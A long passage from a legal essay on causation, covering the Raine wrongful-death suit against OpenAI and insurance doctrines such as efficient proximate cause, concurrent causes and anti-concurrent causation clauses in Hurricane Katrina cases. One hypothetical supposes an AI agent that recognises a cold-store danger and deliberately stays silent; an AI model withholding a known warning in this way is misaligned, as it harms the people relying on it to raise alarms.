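OpenAI replied in November 2025 that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and that it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI says he disguised his intentions to get around its safeguards. In its filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, the company attributes the harm "directly and proximately, in whole or in part" to his misuse.

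His history of suicidal thoughts bears on cause in fact, because he might have died even without ChatGPT. It does not settle that question, because a chatbot's replies may make the difference for someone already at risk. The argument about misuse concerns legal cause. OpenAI's terms of use may weaken that argument, because a company that forbids people to use its product for self-harm has foreseen that some will try. California's standard jury instructions make misuse a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. The 100 referrals are also evidence of foresight, but they are better evidence that OpenAI took some care.

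Hart and Honoré's test does not clearly help OpenAI either, because a teenager in a suicidal crisis is not clearly making a free and informed choice. Even an adult's choice may not break the chain of causation if the defendant had a duty to guard against it. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the House of Lords held the police responsible for the suicide of a prisoner of sound mind because they had accepted a duty to protect him from killing himself. The parties dispute whether OpenAI owed its users a comparable duty, and an English decision does not bind a Californian court.

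*Raine* is now part of a larger set of cases. In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accuse ChatGPT of reinforcing delusional beliefs. If they can prove that, it will be harder to describe those users' later acts as informed. By December 1, 2026, the number of coordinated lawsuits had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families were still learning whether the law could hold the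 company responsible.

### Does calling AI "autonomous" hide human choices?

Kim would object to treating an AI's output as an intervening act. A self-driving car leaves the road because of a calculation on its inputs and parameters, and people chose the model, data and learning method that produced those parameters. Kim therefore prefers to call this automation. Calling the system autonomous makes it easier for the many people behind it to avoid liability, and could lead lawmakers to give up on prevention and concentrate on compensation.

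Ulgen argues in *A ‘Human-Centric and Lifecycle Approach’ to Legal Responsibility for AI* that AI has causal agency but no legal agency, so it may disrupt the chain of causation unless some human is always responsible during design, development and deployment. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate what these systems produce, but disputes that this prevents a finding of causation. Courts already handle medical malpractice claims in which nobody can be sure how treatment would have affected a patient's recovery.

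An output has human causes, as Kim rightly says, but people may still have been unable to predict it, just as they can't predict a coin toss even though it follows fixed physical laws. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found it difficult to predict how the system would go wrong.

Much of this disagreement disappears because a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm. The cold-store developer could easily have foreseen that its agent would sometimes dismiss a true reading. The reply to Kim is strong only if the kind of harm was unforeseeable. In that case, the victim probably bears the loss unless strict liability applies.

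### The open door and the missing alarm

The technician remains responsible under all three tests. People shut cold-store doors because stock can warm up without anyone noticing, so the $800,000 loss falls within the scope of the risk. Alarm failures are common enough to be foreseeable, and the agent's silence was not a free and informed human act. US courts also generally hold that another party's failure to prevent a harm does not excuse the person who created the danger. They make an exception when responsibility has passed entirely to the other party, but that had not happened here, because staff still had to shut doors even though the store had given the agent the job of raising alarms.

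The developer cannot call the open door a superseding cause, because it came before the agent's silence. Nor can it say the technician's carelessness was none of its concern, since open doors are one of the reasons for having an alarm. The open door and the agent's silence are therefore both legal causes of the $800,000 loss, though the customer must still prove that a person was at fault for the silence.

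The result could change if a human night watchman had seen the stock spoiling and deliberately said nothing, to spite his employer. Hart and Honoré would probably trace the rest of the loss no further back than his decision, leaving the technician responsible for only $200,000. If an AI agent had recognised the same danger and stayed silent, the comparison with a child would leave the technician responsible for the full $1,000,000.

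## Insurance rules for a loss with a covered and an excluded cause

The open door and the missing alarm can both be legal causes of the same $800,000 loss. This causes no immediate difficulty in a negligence claim, because the customer can sue everyone involved. It is harder for an insurer whose policy covers one cause and excludes the other, because the insurer must decide whether to pay for a single loss that has both causes.

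Losses often have both a covered and an excluded cause because of how insurers write policies. An *all-risk* policy covers every cause of damage except those on a list of exclusions. Most losses have at least one cause that is not excluded, and many also have an excluded cause. Judges in the US and England have been deciding such cases for more than a century.

### The cause that set the others in motion

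Under the *efficient proximate cause rule*, a court attributes the whole loss to one governing cause. The standard example is the Supreme Court of California's *Sabella v. Wisler* (1963). A builder put up a house on an old quarry pit filled with loose earth, rock and tree cuttings. Little happened for about four years, until a badly laid sewer pipe began to leak and waste water soaked into the ground for at least three months. One part of the house dropped more than seven inches, and the property's value fell from $18,200 to $10,000. The owners had an all-risk policy that excluded "settling".

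The insurer argued that the loss would not have happened without the settling, which the policy excluded. That was true, but the court refused to decide the claim by a but-for test, because any claim would then fail if an excluded cause appeared anywhere in the chain. The court looked for the cause "that sets others in motion", which it took to be the broken pipe. The policy did not exclude careless plumbing, so the insurer had to pay.

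The court also cited a 1944 case about stored corn, whose facts resemble those of the cold store. A fire destroyed the machinery that aired the corn, and the corn then rotted. The insurance covered fire but not deterioration, and the owner recovered under the policy because the fire had started the deterioration.

This version of the rule is attractive because an investigator can often establish the order of events, but it is not always clear where a chain begins. The trial judge in *Sabella* found that the pipe broke because the ground under it settled, its joints were badly sealed, or both. If the ground settled first, the excluded cause started the chain. The Supreme Court looked one step further back than the settling and blamed the builder's negligence for the break.

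### The most important cause

The same court reconsidered the rule in *Garvey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1989). An extension had begun to pull away from Jack and Rita Garvey's house. The extension had no foundation and was not tied to the main building. The Garveys' policy excluded earth movement but not bad construction. Their expert called the extension "a failure waiting to happen". The insurer's expert thought that both earth movement and bad construction had contributed, but could not say which mattered more.

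The majority held that a jury should decide which cause was *predominant*. *Sabella* had used "sets others in motion" and "predominating" interchangeably. The majority preferred "predominating" because a court might take "moving cause" to mean only the trigger and wrongly reject a claim.

Justice Mosk objected that this test had no standards, so owners would always claim, insurers would always refuse, and juries would choose between them arbitrarily. The majority replied that a reasonable juror could find that bad construction was the main cause. Juries have found for homeowners under the rule, as in *State Farm Fire & Casualty Co. v. Von Der Lieth* (1991), where the court upheld a verdict that other people's negligence was the efficient proximate cause of the loss.

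Mosk's criticism is strongest when both causes were necessary, because the but-for test cannot rank them. A jury has to use some other criterion, such as which cause was more unusual or which it finds more blameworthy.

### Opposite answers from the same facts

Suppose a factory's policy covers defects in the software that runs its machines but excludes careless work by staff. A worker bumps a position sensor on a robot arm. A sound control program would have stopped the arm, but this one is defective and swings it at full speed into a machine worth $500,000.

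The worker's bump started the chain of events, so under the trigger version of the rule the insurer pays nothing. A jury looking for the predominant cause could easily choose the defect, because workers bump into things all the time and the program should have been able to handle it. The insurer would then pay $500,000.

Courts have disagreed in much the same way. *Garvey* describes an earlier California case, *Premier Insurance v. Welch* (1983), in which someone carelessly damaged a drain and a house slid off its foundation after heavy rain. The policy covered negligence but excluded water damage. The trial judge named the rain as the efficient proximate cause, so the owner recovered nothing. The Court of Appeal applied the same rule, named the damaged drain, and made the insurer pay. The rain set off the slide, but the drain was arguably the more important cause, because the house would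 have survived the storm with an intact drain.

Justice Broussard, who also dissented in *Garvey*, gave the example of a fire policy that excludes falling trees. The policy would pay if fire brought a tree down on the house, but not if a falling tree started a fire that burned the house down. Most people who buy fire insurance would be more likely to expect coverage for the second loss than for the first. The majority answered that modern policies deal with fire separately, which protects those homeowners but does not justify the rule itself.

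### A filed trigger and a bump in the road

Under the *concurrent cause doctrine*, a loss is covered if any one of its combined causes is covered, so there is no need to choose a governing cause. The doctrine comes from the Supreme Court of California's decision in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Partridge* (1973).

Wayne Partridge had filed the trigger mechanism of his pistol so it would fire at a very light touch. One evening in 1969 he took two friends hunting jackrabbits from his car. When he drove off the road to keep a rabbit in his headlights, the car hit a bump and the pistol went off. The bullet paralysed one of the friends, Vanida Neilson.

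State Farm had sold Partridge two policies. His car policy, with a $15,000 limit, clearly applied. His home policy, with a $25,000 limit, covered his liability to other people but excluded injuries arising from the use of a car. The court made State Farm pay under both policies, a total of $40,000.

The court found the efficient proximate cause rule unhelpful because Partridge had filed the pistol's trigger and driven carelessly, and neither act had led to the other. Either act was also enough to make him liable for the injury. The court imagined that he had instead lent the pistol to a friend, who then drove carelessly in his own car and injured a passenger. Partridge's home insurance would cover his liability for filing the trigger, and the friend's car insurance would cover the friend's liability for the driving. The court reasoned that State Farm should not avoid paying under the home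 insurance just because one man had done both.

Among older cases, this is probably the closest to an accident in which a person's mistake sets off a dangerous AI system. The injury required both the filed trigger and the bump. The pistol's part in the injury can be traced to the person who had made it dangerous, as an AI system's part can.

Justice Kaufman agreed with the result in *Garvey* but thought *Partridge* was wrong. He swapped the two men's insurance in the imagined case, so that the driver had only a home policy and the man who filed the trigger had only a car policy. Both men would still be liable to the passenger, but neither insurer would have to pay. A person's liability therefore does not show that a particular policy covers it. This seems right, and it is a reason not to treat an insurance judgment as a finding about who was responsible.

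Kaufman also thought that *Partridge* did have a governing cause. The pistol was already dangerous, but the careless driving made it fire, so he called the driving the efficient or predominant cause. That fits *Sabella*, where the loose ground was also an existing danger that caused damage only once something disturbed it. But a jury could reasonably disagree with him, because cars hit bumps every day and pistols in them rarely fire.

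Both policies used the phrase "arising out of" the use of a vehicle, one to grant cover and the other to exclude it. Courts read grants of cover broadly and exclusions narrowly because the insurer wrote both. Unlike an accident investigator, a judge could therefore find that the same accident arose from the use of a car under one policy but not under the other. The court noted this possibility but said it did not need to rely on it.

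### A leaking house in Florida

In *Garvey*, the California court confined *Partridge* to liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to other people. The majority feared that owners claiming for damage to their own property could nearly always find some covered cause, which would turn an all-risk policy into an "all loss" policy and raise ordinary customers' premiums. Mosk answered that customers had already paid for cover against those causes, and that the doctrine applies only to substantial causes. The majority left room for an exception when an aircraft hits a house during an earthquake.

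Florida also applies the doctrine to property insurance, as in its Supreme Court's decision in *Sebo v. American Home Assurance Company, Inc* (2016). John Sebo bought a four-year-old house in April 2005 and insured it for more than $8 million. By the end of May, rain was leaking in. Hurricane Wilma damaged the house further in October, and it eventually had to be demolished. His all-risk policy excluded defective design and construction but covered the rain and wind. The insurer offered only $50,000, for mould.

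The court held that the rain and the defects had "acted in concert" and that it could not identify any efficient cause, so it applied the concurrent cause doctrine in Sebo's favour. The efficient proximate cause rule still applies in Florida where one cause leads to another. The court cited a 1917 case about a policy that covered fire but excluded explosions, in which it had said that when a fire causes an explosion, the fire is the proximate cause of the whole loss.

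Sebo's loss may have had a main cause. A house in Florida should withstand ordinary rain, and his leaked within weeks of the purchase. A Californian jury might well have found the defects to be the predominant cause, leaving him with little more than the mould payment. In *Garvey*, by contrast, the homeowners wanted bad construction to be the main cause because their policy covered it. The court in Sebo's case also treated the damage as a single loss, although his property manager had listed many of the leaks four months before the hurricane.

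The Second District Court of Appeal had warned that the doctrine would make exclusions worthless. The judges who overturned its decision disagreed, and pointed out that the insurer had worded other parts of the policy to avoid the doctrine but had not done so here. Justice Polston dissented for a different reason, which was that neither side had asked the lower courts to choose between the two rules.

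Insurers can therefore avoid the doctrine in advance. RumbergerKirk's *Resolving the Multiple Peril Puzzle in First Party Insurance Claims* advises them to use wording that overrides both rules, as many do with *anti-concurrent causation clauses*. California gives them less freedom. In *Howell v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Co* (1990), a case about landslide damage, the California Court of Appeal held that an insurer may not exclude a loss whose efficient proximate cause is covered.

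### The English approach

English courts also look for a proximate cause, but they accept that a loss can have more than one. The Court of Appeal's *The University of Exeter v Allianz Insurance PLC* (2023) reviews the main cases. In *Leyland Shipping* (1918), a German submarine torpedoed a ship, which reached port but had to anchor in an exposed outer harbour. It sank there three days later. The owners were insured against the dangers of the sea but not the consequences of war. The House of Lords held that the torpedo caused the loss, because the cause that matters is the one "proximate in efficiency", not the latest in time.

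Judges used to describe identifying the cause of a loss as a matter of common sense. The Supreme Court has since said that courts should ask whether the cause made the loss inevitable in the ordinary course of events. Human actions do not usually break the connection between the cause and the loss unless they are wholly unreasonable or erratic.

The Exeter case shows that an excluded cause can precede the loss by decades. In 2021, builders dug up a bomb the Luftwaffe had dropped in 1942. A disposal team tried to open its casing without setting off the explosive inside, but the whole bomb went off and damaged the university's halls of residence. The university's policy excluded loss "occasioned by war". The trial judge held that the dropping of the bomb 79 years earlier was the proximate cause, even though people had deliberately triggered the explosion. He added that the exclusion would still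 apply if the bomb and the decision to detonate it were equal causes. The university lost its appeal.

That second point comes from *Wayne Tank* (1974). A company installed factory equipment with a plastic pipe that could not withstand the equipment's heater. One of its employees switched the heater on and left it running overnight before anyone had tested it, and the factory burned down. The company's liability policy covered the employee's carelessness but excluded damage caused by the condition of goods the company supplied. The court held that the exclusion would prevail even if the two causes were equal, because the insurer had expressly refused to cover one of them and paying the claim would make that refusal meaningless.

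The result is different if the policy does not mention the second cause. In *The Miss Jay Jay* (1987), rough seas and a badly designed hull were about equal causes of damage to a yacht. The policy covered damage from rough seas and did not exclude bad design, so the insurer had to pay.

### Thousands of small causes

The UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021) dealt with businesses that lost money during the Covid-19 lockdowns. One typical policy covered interruption following any case of a notifiable disease within 25 miles of the business. The insurers argued that the cases near any one business had made no difference, because the government would have imposed a national lockdown even without those cases.

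The lower court had avoided this problem by reading the policy as covering a whole epidemic if at least one case occurred within the 25 miles. The Supreme Court thought this reversed the meaning of the words. The policy covered only the local cases, so the judges had to decide whether those cases had caused a national lockdown.

The judges held that every case of the disease was a proximate cause, and that all were about equally effective. By the Court of Appeal's account, an event can be a proximate cause in combination with many similar events even if it was neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. Otherwise the but-for test would rule out each district's cases as a cause, as with the three waste plants. Cases outside the 25 miles were uninsured but not excluded, so the *Miss Jay Jay* rule applied and the businesses' claims were not reduced.

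The same reasoning might apply if thousands of AI trading agents sold shares at once and forced an exchange to close. A policy that covered the actions of one supplier's agents could pay out even though the exchange would have closed without them.

3VB's *Insurance contract law causation* (2023) considers the decision relevant to all insurance claims with concurrent causes. The decision may not always help policyholders. Fenchurch Law, a firm that acts for them, points out that English courts had been reluctant to find more than one proximate cause, which limited *Wayne Tank*'s harm to policyholders. If judges now find several causes more readily, they will also find an excluded cause among them more often. *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law* disputes that either *Wayne Tank* or *The Miss Jay Jay* is settled law.

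### Why the answer is usually all or nothing

The rules rest on different ideas about causes, and different reasons support them. Each gives its own answer for the robot arm:

| Rule | What it assumes about the causes | Main reason for it | Payment for the $500,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause that set the others in motion | They form a chain with an identifiable start | Insurance against a danger should cover what the danger leads to | Nothing, because the worker's bump came first |
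| Predominant cause | One matters more than the rest | Exclusions keep their value, so premiums stay lower | $500,000 if the jury chooses the defect; otherwise nothing |
| Concurrent cause doctrine | Several can be substantial, with no need to rank them | The customer paid for the covered risk, and the insurer chose the wording | $500,000 if the court treats the bump and the defect as independent |
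| *Wayne Tank* | Two can be equally effective | The insurer expressly refused to pay for one of them | Nothing, if the bump and the defect were equal causes |

Under both the efficient cause rule and the concurrent cause doctrine, a single loss either falls within the insurance contract or does not. A policyholder with a $500,000 loss therefore does not receive $250,000, even if the judge thinks that the two causes mattered equally. Cozen O'Connor's *Concurrent Cause Cases* explains that the policyholder can claim for the entire loss when the efficient cause is covered. National Law Review's *Florida Property Insurers Must Pay All Losses If Any Concurrent Cause Covered* describes the same outcome under the concurrent cause doctrine.

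We could therefore infer very little about the software defect's causal share from a judgment that it was the predominant cause. The payment would be the same whether the jury thought the defect was overwhelmingly important or thought it only just outweighed the bump. If the two causes were equal, the payment would depend on where the case was heard and which cause the policy excluded.

The parties can still use percentages when they settle. If both sides think there is a 60% chance that a jury would choose the defect as the cause, they might settle for 60% of $500,000, or $300,000. The 60% is the factory's estimated chance of winning, which would change if the same accident were litigated in another state. Payments from other parties can also reduce what an insurer owes. Sebo had settled with most of the people he blamed for selling him a defective house, and the Florida court sent the case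 back for the trial judge to consider whether those settlements should reduce what the insurer owed.

The all-or-nothing result applies only to damage that the causes produced together. If the worker's bump had also cracked a $2,000 sensor before the arm moved, careless work alone would have caused that damage, and the insurer would owe nothing for it under any of these rules.

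## Wind or water: dividing losses after Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on August 29, 2005, people there urgently needed to determine how much of a loss wind and water had caused together, and how much one of them had caused alone.

The hurricane damaged houses with winds of more than 100 mph and with a *storm surge*, seawater that the winds drove onto land. Ordinary homeowners' policies covered wind and excluded flood. Owners could buy separate flood insurance through a federal programme, covering up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents. Senter (2006), in *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance*, explains that private insurers sold these flood policies for a commission while taxpayers paid the claims. A company that had sold a family both policies therefore saved its own money whenever its adjuster attributed damage to water.

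### How the clauses work

Under Mississippi's usual rule, the efficient proximate cause rule, a homeowner could recover for a whole loss if wind was its dominant cause. *Anti-concurrent causation clauses* exclude a loss if an excluded cause contributed to it at all, regardless of what other causes contributed or in what order. According to Jones (2007), in *Leonard v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Co*, insurers developed these clauses specifically in response to court decisions that applied the efficient proximate cause rule. The Fifth Circuit added in *Stewart Enterprises, Inc. v. RSUI Indemnity Company, Inc* (2010) that working out which cause was dominant can be difficult and lead to long litigation, which the clauses are meant to avoid.

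A typical clause, from a policy sold by the insurer USAA, has four working parts:

| Wording | What it does |
|---|---|
| "caused directly or indirectly" by flood | Flood need not do the damage itself. If water washes away a post and the porch roof falls, flood caused the loss of the roof indirectly. |
| "regardless of any other cause or event" | It makes no difference that wind also contributed, or even that wind mattered more. |
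| "contributing concurrently" | The exclusion applies if wind and water acted at the same time. |
| "or in any sequence" | It also applies if one came before the other. An owner cannot argue that wind started the chain by driving the sea ashore. |

The clause then excludes "such loss", and most of the litigation was about what that phrase means. If it means all the damage to the house during the hurricane, an inch of floodwater could cancel the cover for a missing roof. If it means only the damage that flood helped to cause, the policy still pays for the roof.

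### $1,661.17 for the Leonards

Paul and Julie Leonard lived less than 200 yards from the sea in Pascagoula, Mississippi. The surge put the ground floor of their house under five feet of water and left the upper floor untouched. They had no flood insurance. Paul Leonard had once asked Nationwide's local agent whether he needed any, and the agent had told him he didn't.

The Leonards estimated the total damage at $130,253.49, and their experts put $47,365.41 of that down to wind. Nationwide sent them a cheque for $1,661.17, after subtracting a $500 deductible. They sued, and Senter, the trial judge, went through the damage item by item:

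| Item | What the evidence showed | Further payment for wind |
|---|---|---|
| Roof shingles and fence | Minor wind damage | None, because Nationwide's cheque was enough |
| Ground-floor window | A hole the size of a golf ball, from something the wind had thrown | $230.76 |
| Outside walls | Wind-blown dirt and scuffs above the water line | $997.40 |
| Garage doors | The surge wrecked them before the wind turned and struck them | None |
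| Garage walls | No substantial evidence of structural damage before the water arrived | None |
| Interior | Damage from the floodwater, with nothing traced to wind | None |

Some of the division was estimated. The $997.40 is exactly half the bill for cleaning and repairing the outside walls. Most of the wall area was above the water line, but photographs showed that the lower part was dirtier and would take longer to clean.

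Whether Nationwide had to pay for the garage doors depended on timing. The surge hit them first, and wind from the west hit them later that day. Senter found that they were already a total loss by then, so the wind caused no further loss. If the wind had turned a few hours earlier, Nationwide might have had to pay for them.

His award came to $1,228.16. Together with the cheque, that gave the Leonards about 2% of the total they had estimated.

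Nationwide appealed, even though the award was small, because the company was fighting over the same clause in hundreds of other cases. Senter had held that the clause did not affect wind damage, even if it happened at the same time as water damage. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas, upheld his award but not his reading of the clause. Jones divided the damage into three classes:

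- damage that wind alone caused, which the policy covered
- damage that water alone caused, which it excluded
- damage that wind caused "concurrently or in any sequence" with water, which it also excluded

She illustrated these with a case in which wind takes off a roof and rain comes in. The policy covers the rain damage. If the surge then floods the same area, the clause excludes the loss that follows. She did not say whether that loss includes the earlier rain damage. If it does, later flooding can cause homeowners to lose cover for damage they had already suffered.

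### A slab in Mississippi

Katrina destroyed John and Claire Tuepker's house, leaving only the concrete slab. Garwood (2007), in *Tuepker v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, followed the *Leonard* decision and held that State Farm's clause excluded indivisible damage that wind and water had caused together. State Farm conceded that if wind had blown off the roof first, the policy would cover the roof, even if the surge later destroyed everything else.

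State Farm had worded its clause as a but-for test, excluding losses that "would not have occurred in the absence of" a flood. If wind and surge hit a house at the same moment, and either alone would have flattened it, the loss would have occurred without the flood. Taken literally, the clause therefore does not exclude that loss, just as neither cause of the deleted database counts as a cause under the but-for test. Nationwide's clause would exclude it, because that clause requires only that flood helped to cause the loss. Garwood did not think the difference in wording mattered much, and it was never tested at trial because the two sides had agreed in advance what State Farm would pay depending on the result of the appeal.

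### *Corban* and the ruined carpet

In both cases the Fifth Circuit was predicting how the Mississippi Supreme Court would read these clauses. Two years later, the Mississippi court read them differently.

Magruder and Margaret Corban owned a large two-storey house several hundred feet from the coast, with a guest cottage and other outbuildings. They had bought a homeowner's policy and a federal flood policy through USAA. They claimed $1,607,926 and received $433,903.77, according to Randolph (2009) in *Margaret Corban v. United Services Automobile Association*. Of this, $350,000 was the maximum under the flood policy, only $39,971.91 was for wind damage to the buildings, and the rest was for things such as living expenses and jewellery. That left $1,174,022.23 unpaid.

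USAA's engineers had concluded that flooding and waves caused all the damage to the first-floor living area. Its adjuster relied on their report and his own inspection, and paid mainly for roofs, paint and minor repairs. The Corbans later hired experts who thought that wind had destroyed the house and other buildings before the surge arrived. If those experts were right about the order of events, the homeowner's policy covered most of what USAA had refused to pay.

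USAA read its own clause less harshly than it could have. In the example it gave the court, wind opens the roof and rain soaks a carpet, then the surge breaks through the walls and destroys it. USAA said it would still owe the cost of drying and cleaning the carpet, but not of replacing it. Nationwide, which was not a party but joined the argument because the result would affect it, objected that this means paying to clean a carpet that no longer exists.

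Suppose the carpet was worth $5,000 and would have cost $600 to dry and clean. The homeowner's policy pays $600 under USAA's approach, and the remaining $4,400 is a flood loss. The homeowner's policy pays nothing under Nationwide's approach.

Nationwide is right that nobody will ever clean the carpet, but the $600 makes up for value the owner had already lost. If a driver dents a parked car and a tree flattens it that night, most people would think the driver still owes for the dent.

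Randolph reached a similar conclusion from the wording of the policy, which insured "loss" without defining the word. In ordinary use, he reasoned, a loss happens at the moment the owner is deprived of property or the property is damaged. The policy's payment rules fit this reading, because they refer to the value of property "at the time of loss" and to its condition "just before the loss". The owner's right to payment begins at the moment of loss, and no later event can remove it. Likewise, if flood ruins something that wind then hits, the loss remains a flood loss.

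Nationwide had argued that the hurricane was a single event and that nobody could determine the loss until it was over, so the policy excluded anything the surge would have destroyed anyway. The court replied that the policy never mentioned hurricanes, which can last for days. Nationwide's argument also fails under the NESS test, because wind that destroyed property first caused that loss even if the surge would have destroyed the property later. Similarly, an engineer who wipes a disk cannot blame an agent that would have deleted the data later.

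### When the clause still applies

After *Corban*, the USAA clause applies in Mississippi only if wind and flood converge at the same time and act together to cause a loss. Neither side had presented evidence of that, so the court sent the case back for a jury to decide which losses came from wind and which from flood.

This leaves the words "in any sequence" with very little effect. Randolph held that they conflicted with the policy's payment rules, and that a court should resolve such a conflict in the customer's favour. I think the result is fair for a roof that wind tears off before any water arrives, since flood played no part in that loss. It is less convincing for a wall that floodwater weakens and wind later knocks down. The weakening is a flood loss, but the wall might have survived the wind if it had been sound, so the collapse has two causes that acted in sequence. The court's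 account of separate losses does not make clear who should pay for the collapse.

### Who has to prove what

The Corbans' policy gave all-risk cover for the buildings. For belongings it gave *named-peril* cover, which pays only for causes on a list, such as windstorm. The court gave the two kinds of cover different burdens of proof:

| | Buildings (all-risk) | Belongings (named-peril) |
|---|---|---|
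| What the Corbans had to prove | That they had suffered a direct physical loss | That wind had caused the loss |
| What USAA had to prove | That flood had caused the loss or contributed to it concurrently | Nothing, unless the Corbans proved that wind had caused it |
| Result if nobody could prove the cause | USAA paid | USAA did not pay |

Each side had to prove its point by a *preponderance of the evidence*, the American term for the balance of probabilities. USAA accepted that it would have to pay for damage to buildings if nobody could determine the cause.

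Suppose the surge tears through a living room and leaves no evidence of what the wind had done there earlier. USAA would have to pay for the floor, which is part of the building, but not for the sofa, which is personal property, even though both went through the same wind and water. The court has decided only who bears the loss when the evidence is missing, not that wind ruined the floor.

A storm surge often removes the evidence of whether wind or water caused the damage, so who bears the burden of proof can affect the outcome more than good engineering analysis. The burden also affects how the parties behave before a claim. An insurer that has to prove flood damage has a reason to send someone to photograph the water line as soon as the roads open.

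### Were the levees a separate cause?

In New Orleans, levees along three canals broke, and about 80% of the city was under water at one point. The owners' policies there excluded flood but not negligence. They argued that their losses came from careless design, construction and maintenance of the levees, and that "flood" in their policies meant only a natural flood.

The trial judge agreed that the word "flood" was ambiguous in most of the policies. In *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation*, King (2007) disagreed, writing for the Fifth Circuit. She held that a flood happens when a body of water overflows onto normally dry land, which levees exist to prevent. If careless work on a levee meant that the overflow was not a flood, she reasoned, insurers could hardly ever exclude floods where there were levees. Nearly any disaster would seem man-made to someone who thought people should have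 prepared for it better. Claims Journal (2007) reported an estimate that the decision would save insurers $1 billion.

The owners also relied on the efficient proximate cause rule, claiming that negligence was the governing cause. King answered that the rule needs at least two distinct causes, and that the only force that had damaged these properties was flood. The negligence had not harmed them in any other way. She therefore did not need to decide whether Louisiana would enforce an anti-concurrent causation clause. (One of the insurers, Aegis, had deleted the clause from its policy, and the flood exclusion protected it anyway.)

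She compared the claim with an earlier one from California, made under a policy that covered arson but excluded brush fires. An arsonist had started a brush fire, and the policy did not cover the loss because the owners had suffered a single fire that was both arson and a brush fire.

The Fifth Circuit took a similar view in a case about a Louisiana construction yard that Hurricane Rita flooded in 2005. The yard's policy defined wind damage broadly enough that it might include water blown onto the site, so the owner argued that the surge counted as wind damage. In *Arctic Slope Regional Corporation v. Affiliated FM Insurance Co*, Jones (2009) answered that even if the surge fitted both definitions, the policy excluded it as a flood.

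Other cases are harder to reconcile with King's reasoning. In *Sabella*, the leaking pipe damaged the house only by making the ground settle, yet the California court treated the plumbing as a separate cause. In a Missouri case that Jones described in *Leonard*, a vandal removed sandbags from a levee and the Mississippi River flooded a go-kart track. The policy covered vandalism and excluded flood. The court treated the two as separate causes, and the insurer avoided paying because its policy had an anti-concurrent causation clause. It is hard to see why removing sandbags should be a separate cause from the flood when building a weak levee is not.

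Much of the difficulty comes from calling the negligence a separate cause without saying what it was separate from. The flood in New Orleans required both high water from the hurricane and weak levees. Either could have occurred without the other, so the storm and the negligence were separate causes. But the negligence was not separate from the flood in this way, because the storm and the weak levees produced the flood together. An exclusion for flood therefore applies to losses from both causes. The owners would have had a better argument against an exclusion for hurricanes.

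The decision is therefore consistent with the levee builders having helped cause the losses. King accepted, for the purposes of the appeal, that the canal water would not have reached the owners' properties without the negligence, which makes the negligence a cause in fact by the ordinary but-for test. But this did not help owners whose policies excluded the flood.

The same check helps with AI systems, where people can easily count one failure several times. Suppose that the developer of the cold-store agent tested it carelessly, that the agent therefore learned to rely on its records over its sensors, and that it then raised no alarm. These are three stages of one sequence, so listing "poor testing", "a flawed model" and "a missing alarm" beside "an open door" could wrongly suggest that three of four separate causes were on the AI side. Listing the stages helps show which person or company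 to ask about the missing alarm, but it does not make the alarm's absence contribute three times as much to the loss. The open door is a separate cause, because the technician could have shut it whatever the developer had done.

### States that refuse the clauses, and Texas

By 2007, most states that had considered anti-concurrent causation clauses enforced them. Jones named Washington and West Virginia as the only states whose courts did not let insurers use the clauses to avoid the efficient proximate cause rule, while California and North Dakota had written the rule into statute.

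In an Alabama case, lightning brought down a retaining wall beside a swimming pool, and months later cracks appeared in the house. The policy covered lightning but excluded earth movement. Alabama's supreme court refused to strike down the clause because insurers and customers are free to agree on a different rule. In Washington, an exclusion cannot defeat a claim when a covered cause sets off a chain of events that ends in an excluded one. Under that rule, the Alabama owners could probably have recovered if they showed that the lightning had started the earth movement.

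The best argument for enforcing the clauses is that insurers set their prices based on the wording, which state regulators have usually approved. But people on the coast buy wind insurance mainly for storms that also bring water. Senter thought that a related exclusion in the Leonards' policy, read literally, would make the wind cover illusory for people who live where flooding is most likely.

Texas enforces the clauses, and its leading case applied one to a cost that could not be divided between wind and flood. In 2008, Hurricane Ike damaged an apartment complex in Galveston with both. As Shehane (2015) explains in *Texas Supreme Court Interprets Concurrent-Causation-Clause in Insurance Policy*, a city ordinance required complexes to meet current building standards if the damage reached 50% of their market value. The owner's policy covered the cost of complying only if it also covered the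 damage that had triggered the ordinance. A jury found for the owner, but according to MDJW's *Texas Supreme Court Tackles Concurrent Causation and Upholds Exclusion* (2015), the Texas Supreme Court refused to reinstate the $3.7 million verdict. The city had relied on the combined wind and flood damage, so flood had contributed to the cost.

Suppose that the complex was worth $20 million, and that wind and flood each did $6 million of damage to different parts of it, so an adjuster could separate the two. Together the losses come to 60% of the complex's value, which triggers the ordinance, but either alone would be 30%, which would not. The cost of the new building work is therefore indivisible, even though the damage that led to it can be separated. The same is true of the two waste plants that each discharge 50 units into a river.

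A court that enforces these clauses may still refuse to extend them. Stewart Enterprises owned cemeteries and funeral homes in New Orleans, and its insurance covered both wind and flood up to a limit. Its insurer argued that, even within that limit, the policy covered damage from wind alone or flood alone, but not from both together. The Fifth Circuit admitted that this was the most straightforward reading of the policy, but called the result absurd and did not require the company to prove "a windless flood".

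### Dividing a loss by time and place

Although the courts disagreed about the clauses, their decisions suggest a workable procedure for any loss with several causes:

1. Divide the damage into the smallest pieces that the evidence supports, such as a window, the part of a wall above the water line, or a pallet of stock.
2. Date each piece by when the property suffered the harm, rather than when its causes began. The defects in a levee may be decades older than the flood.
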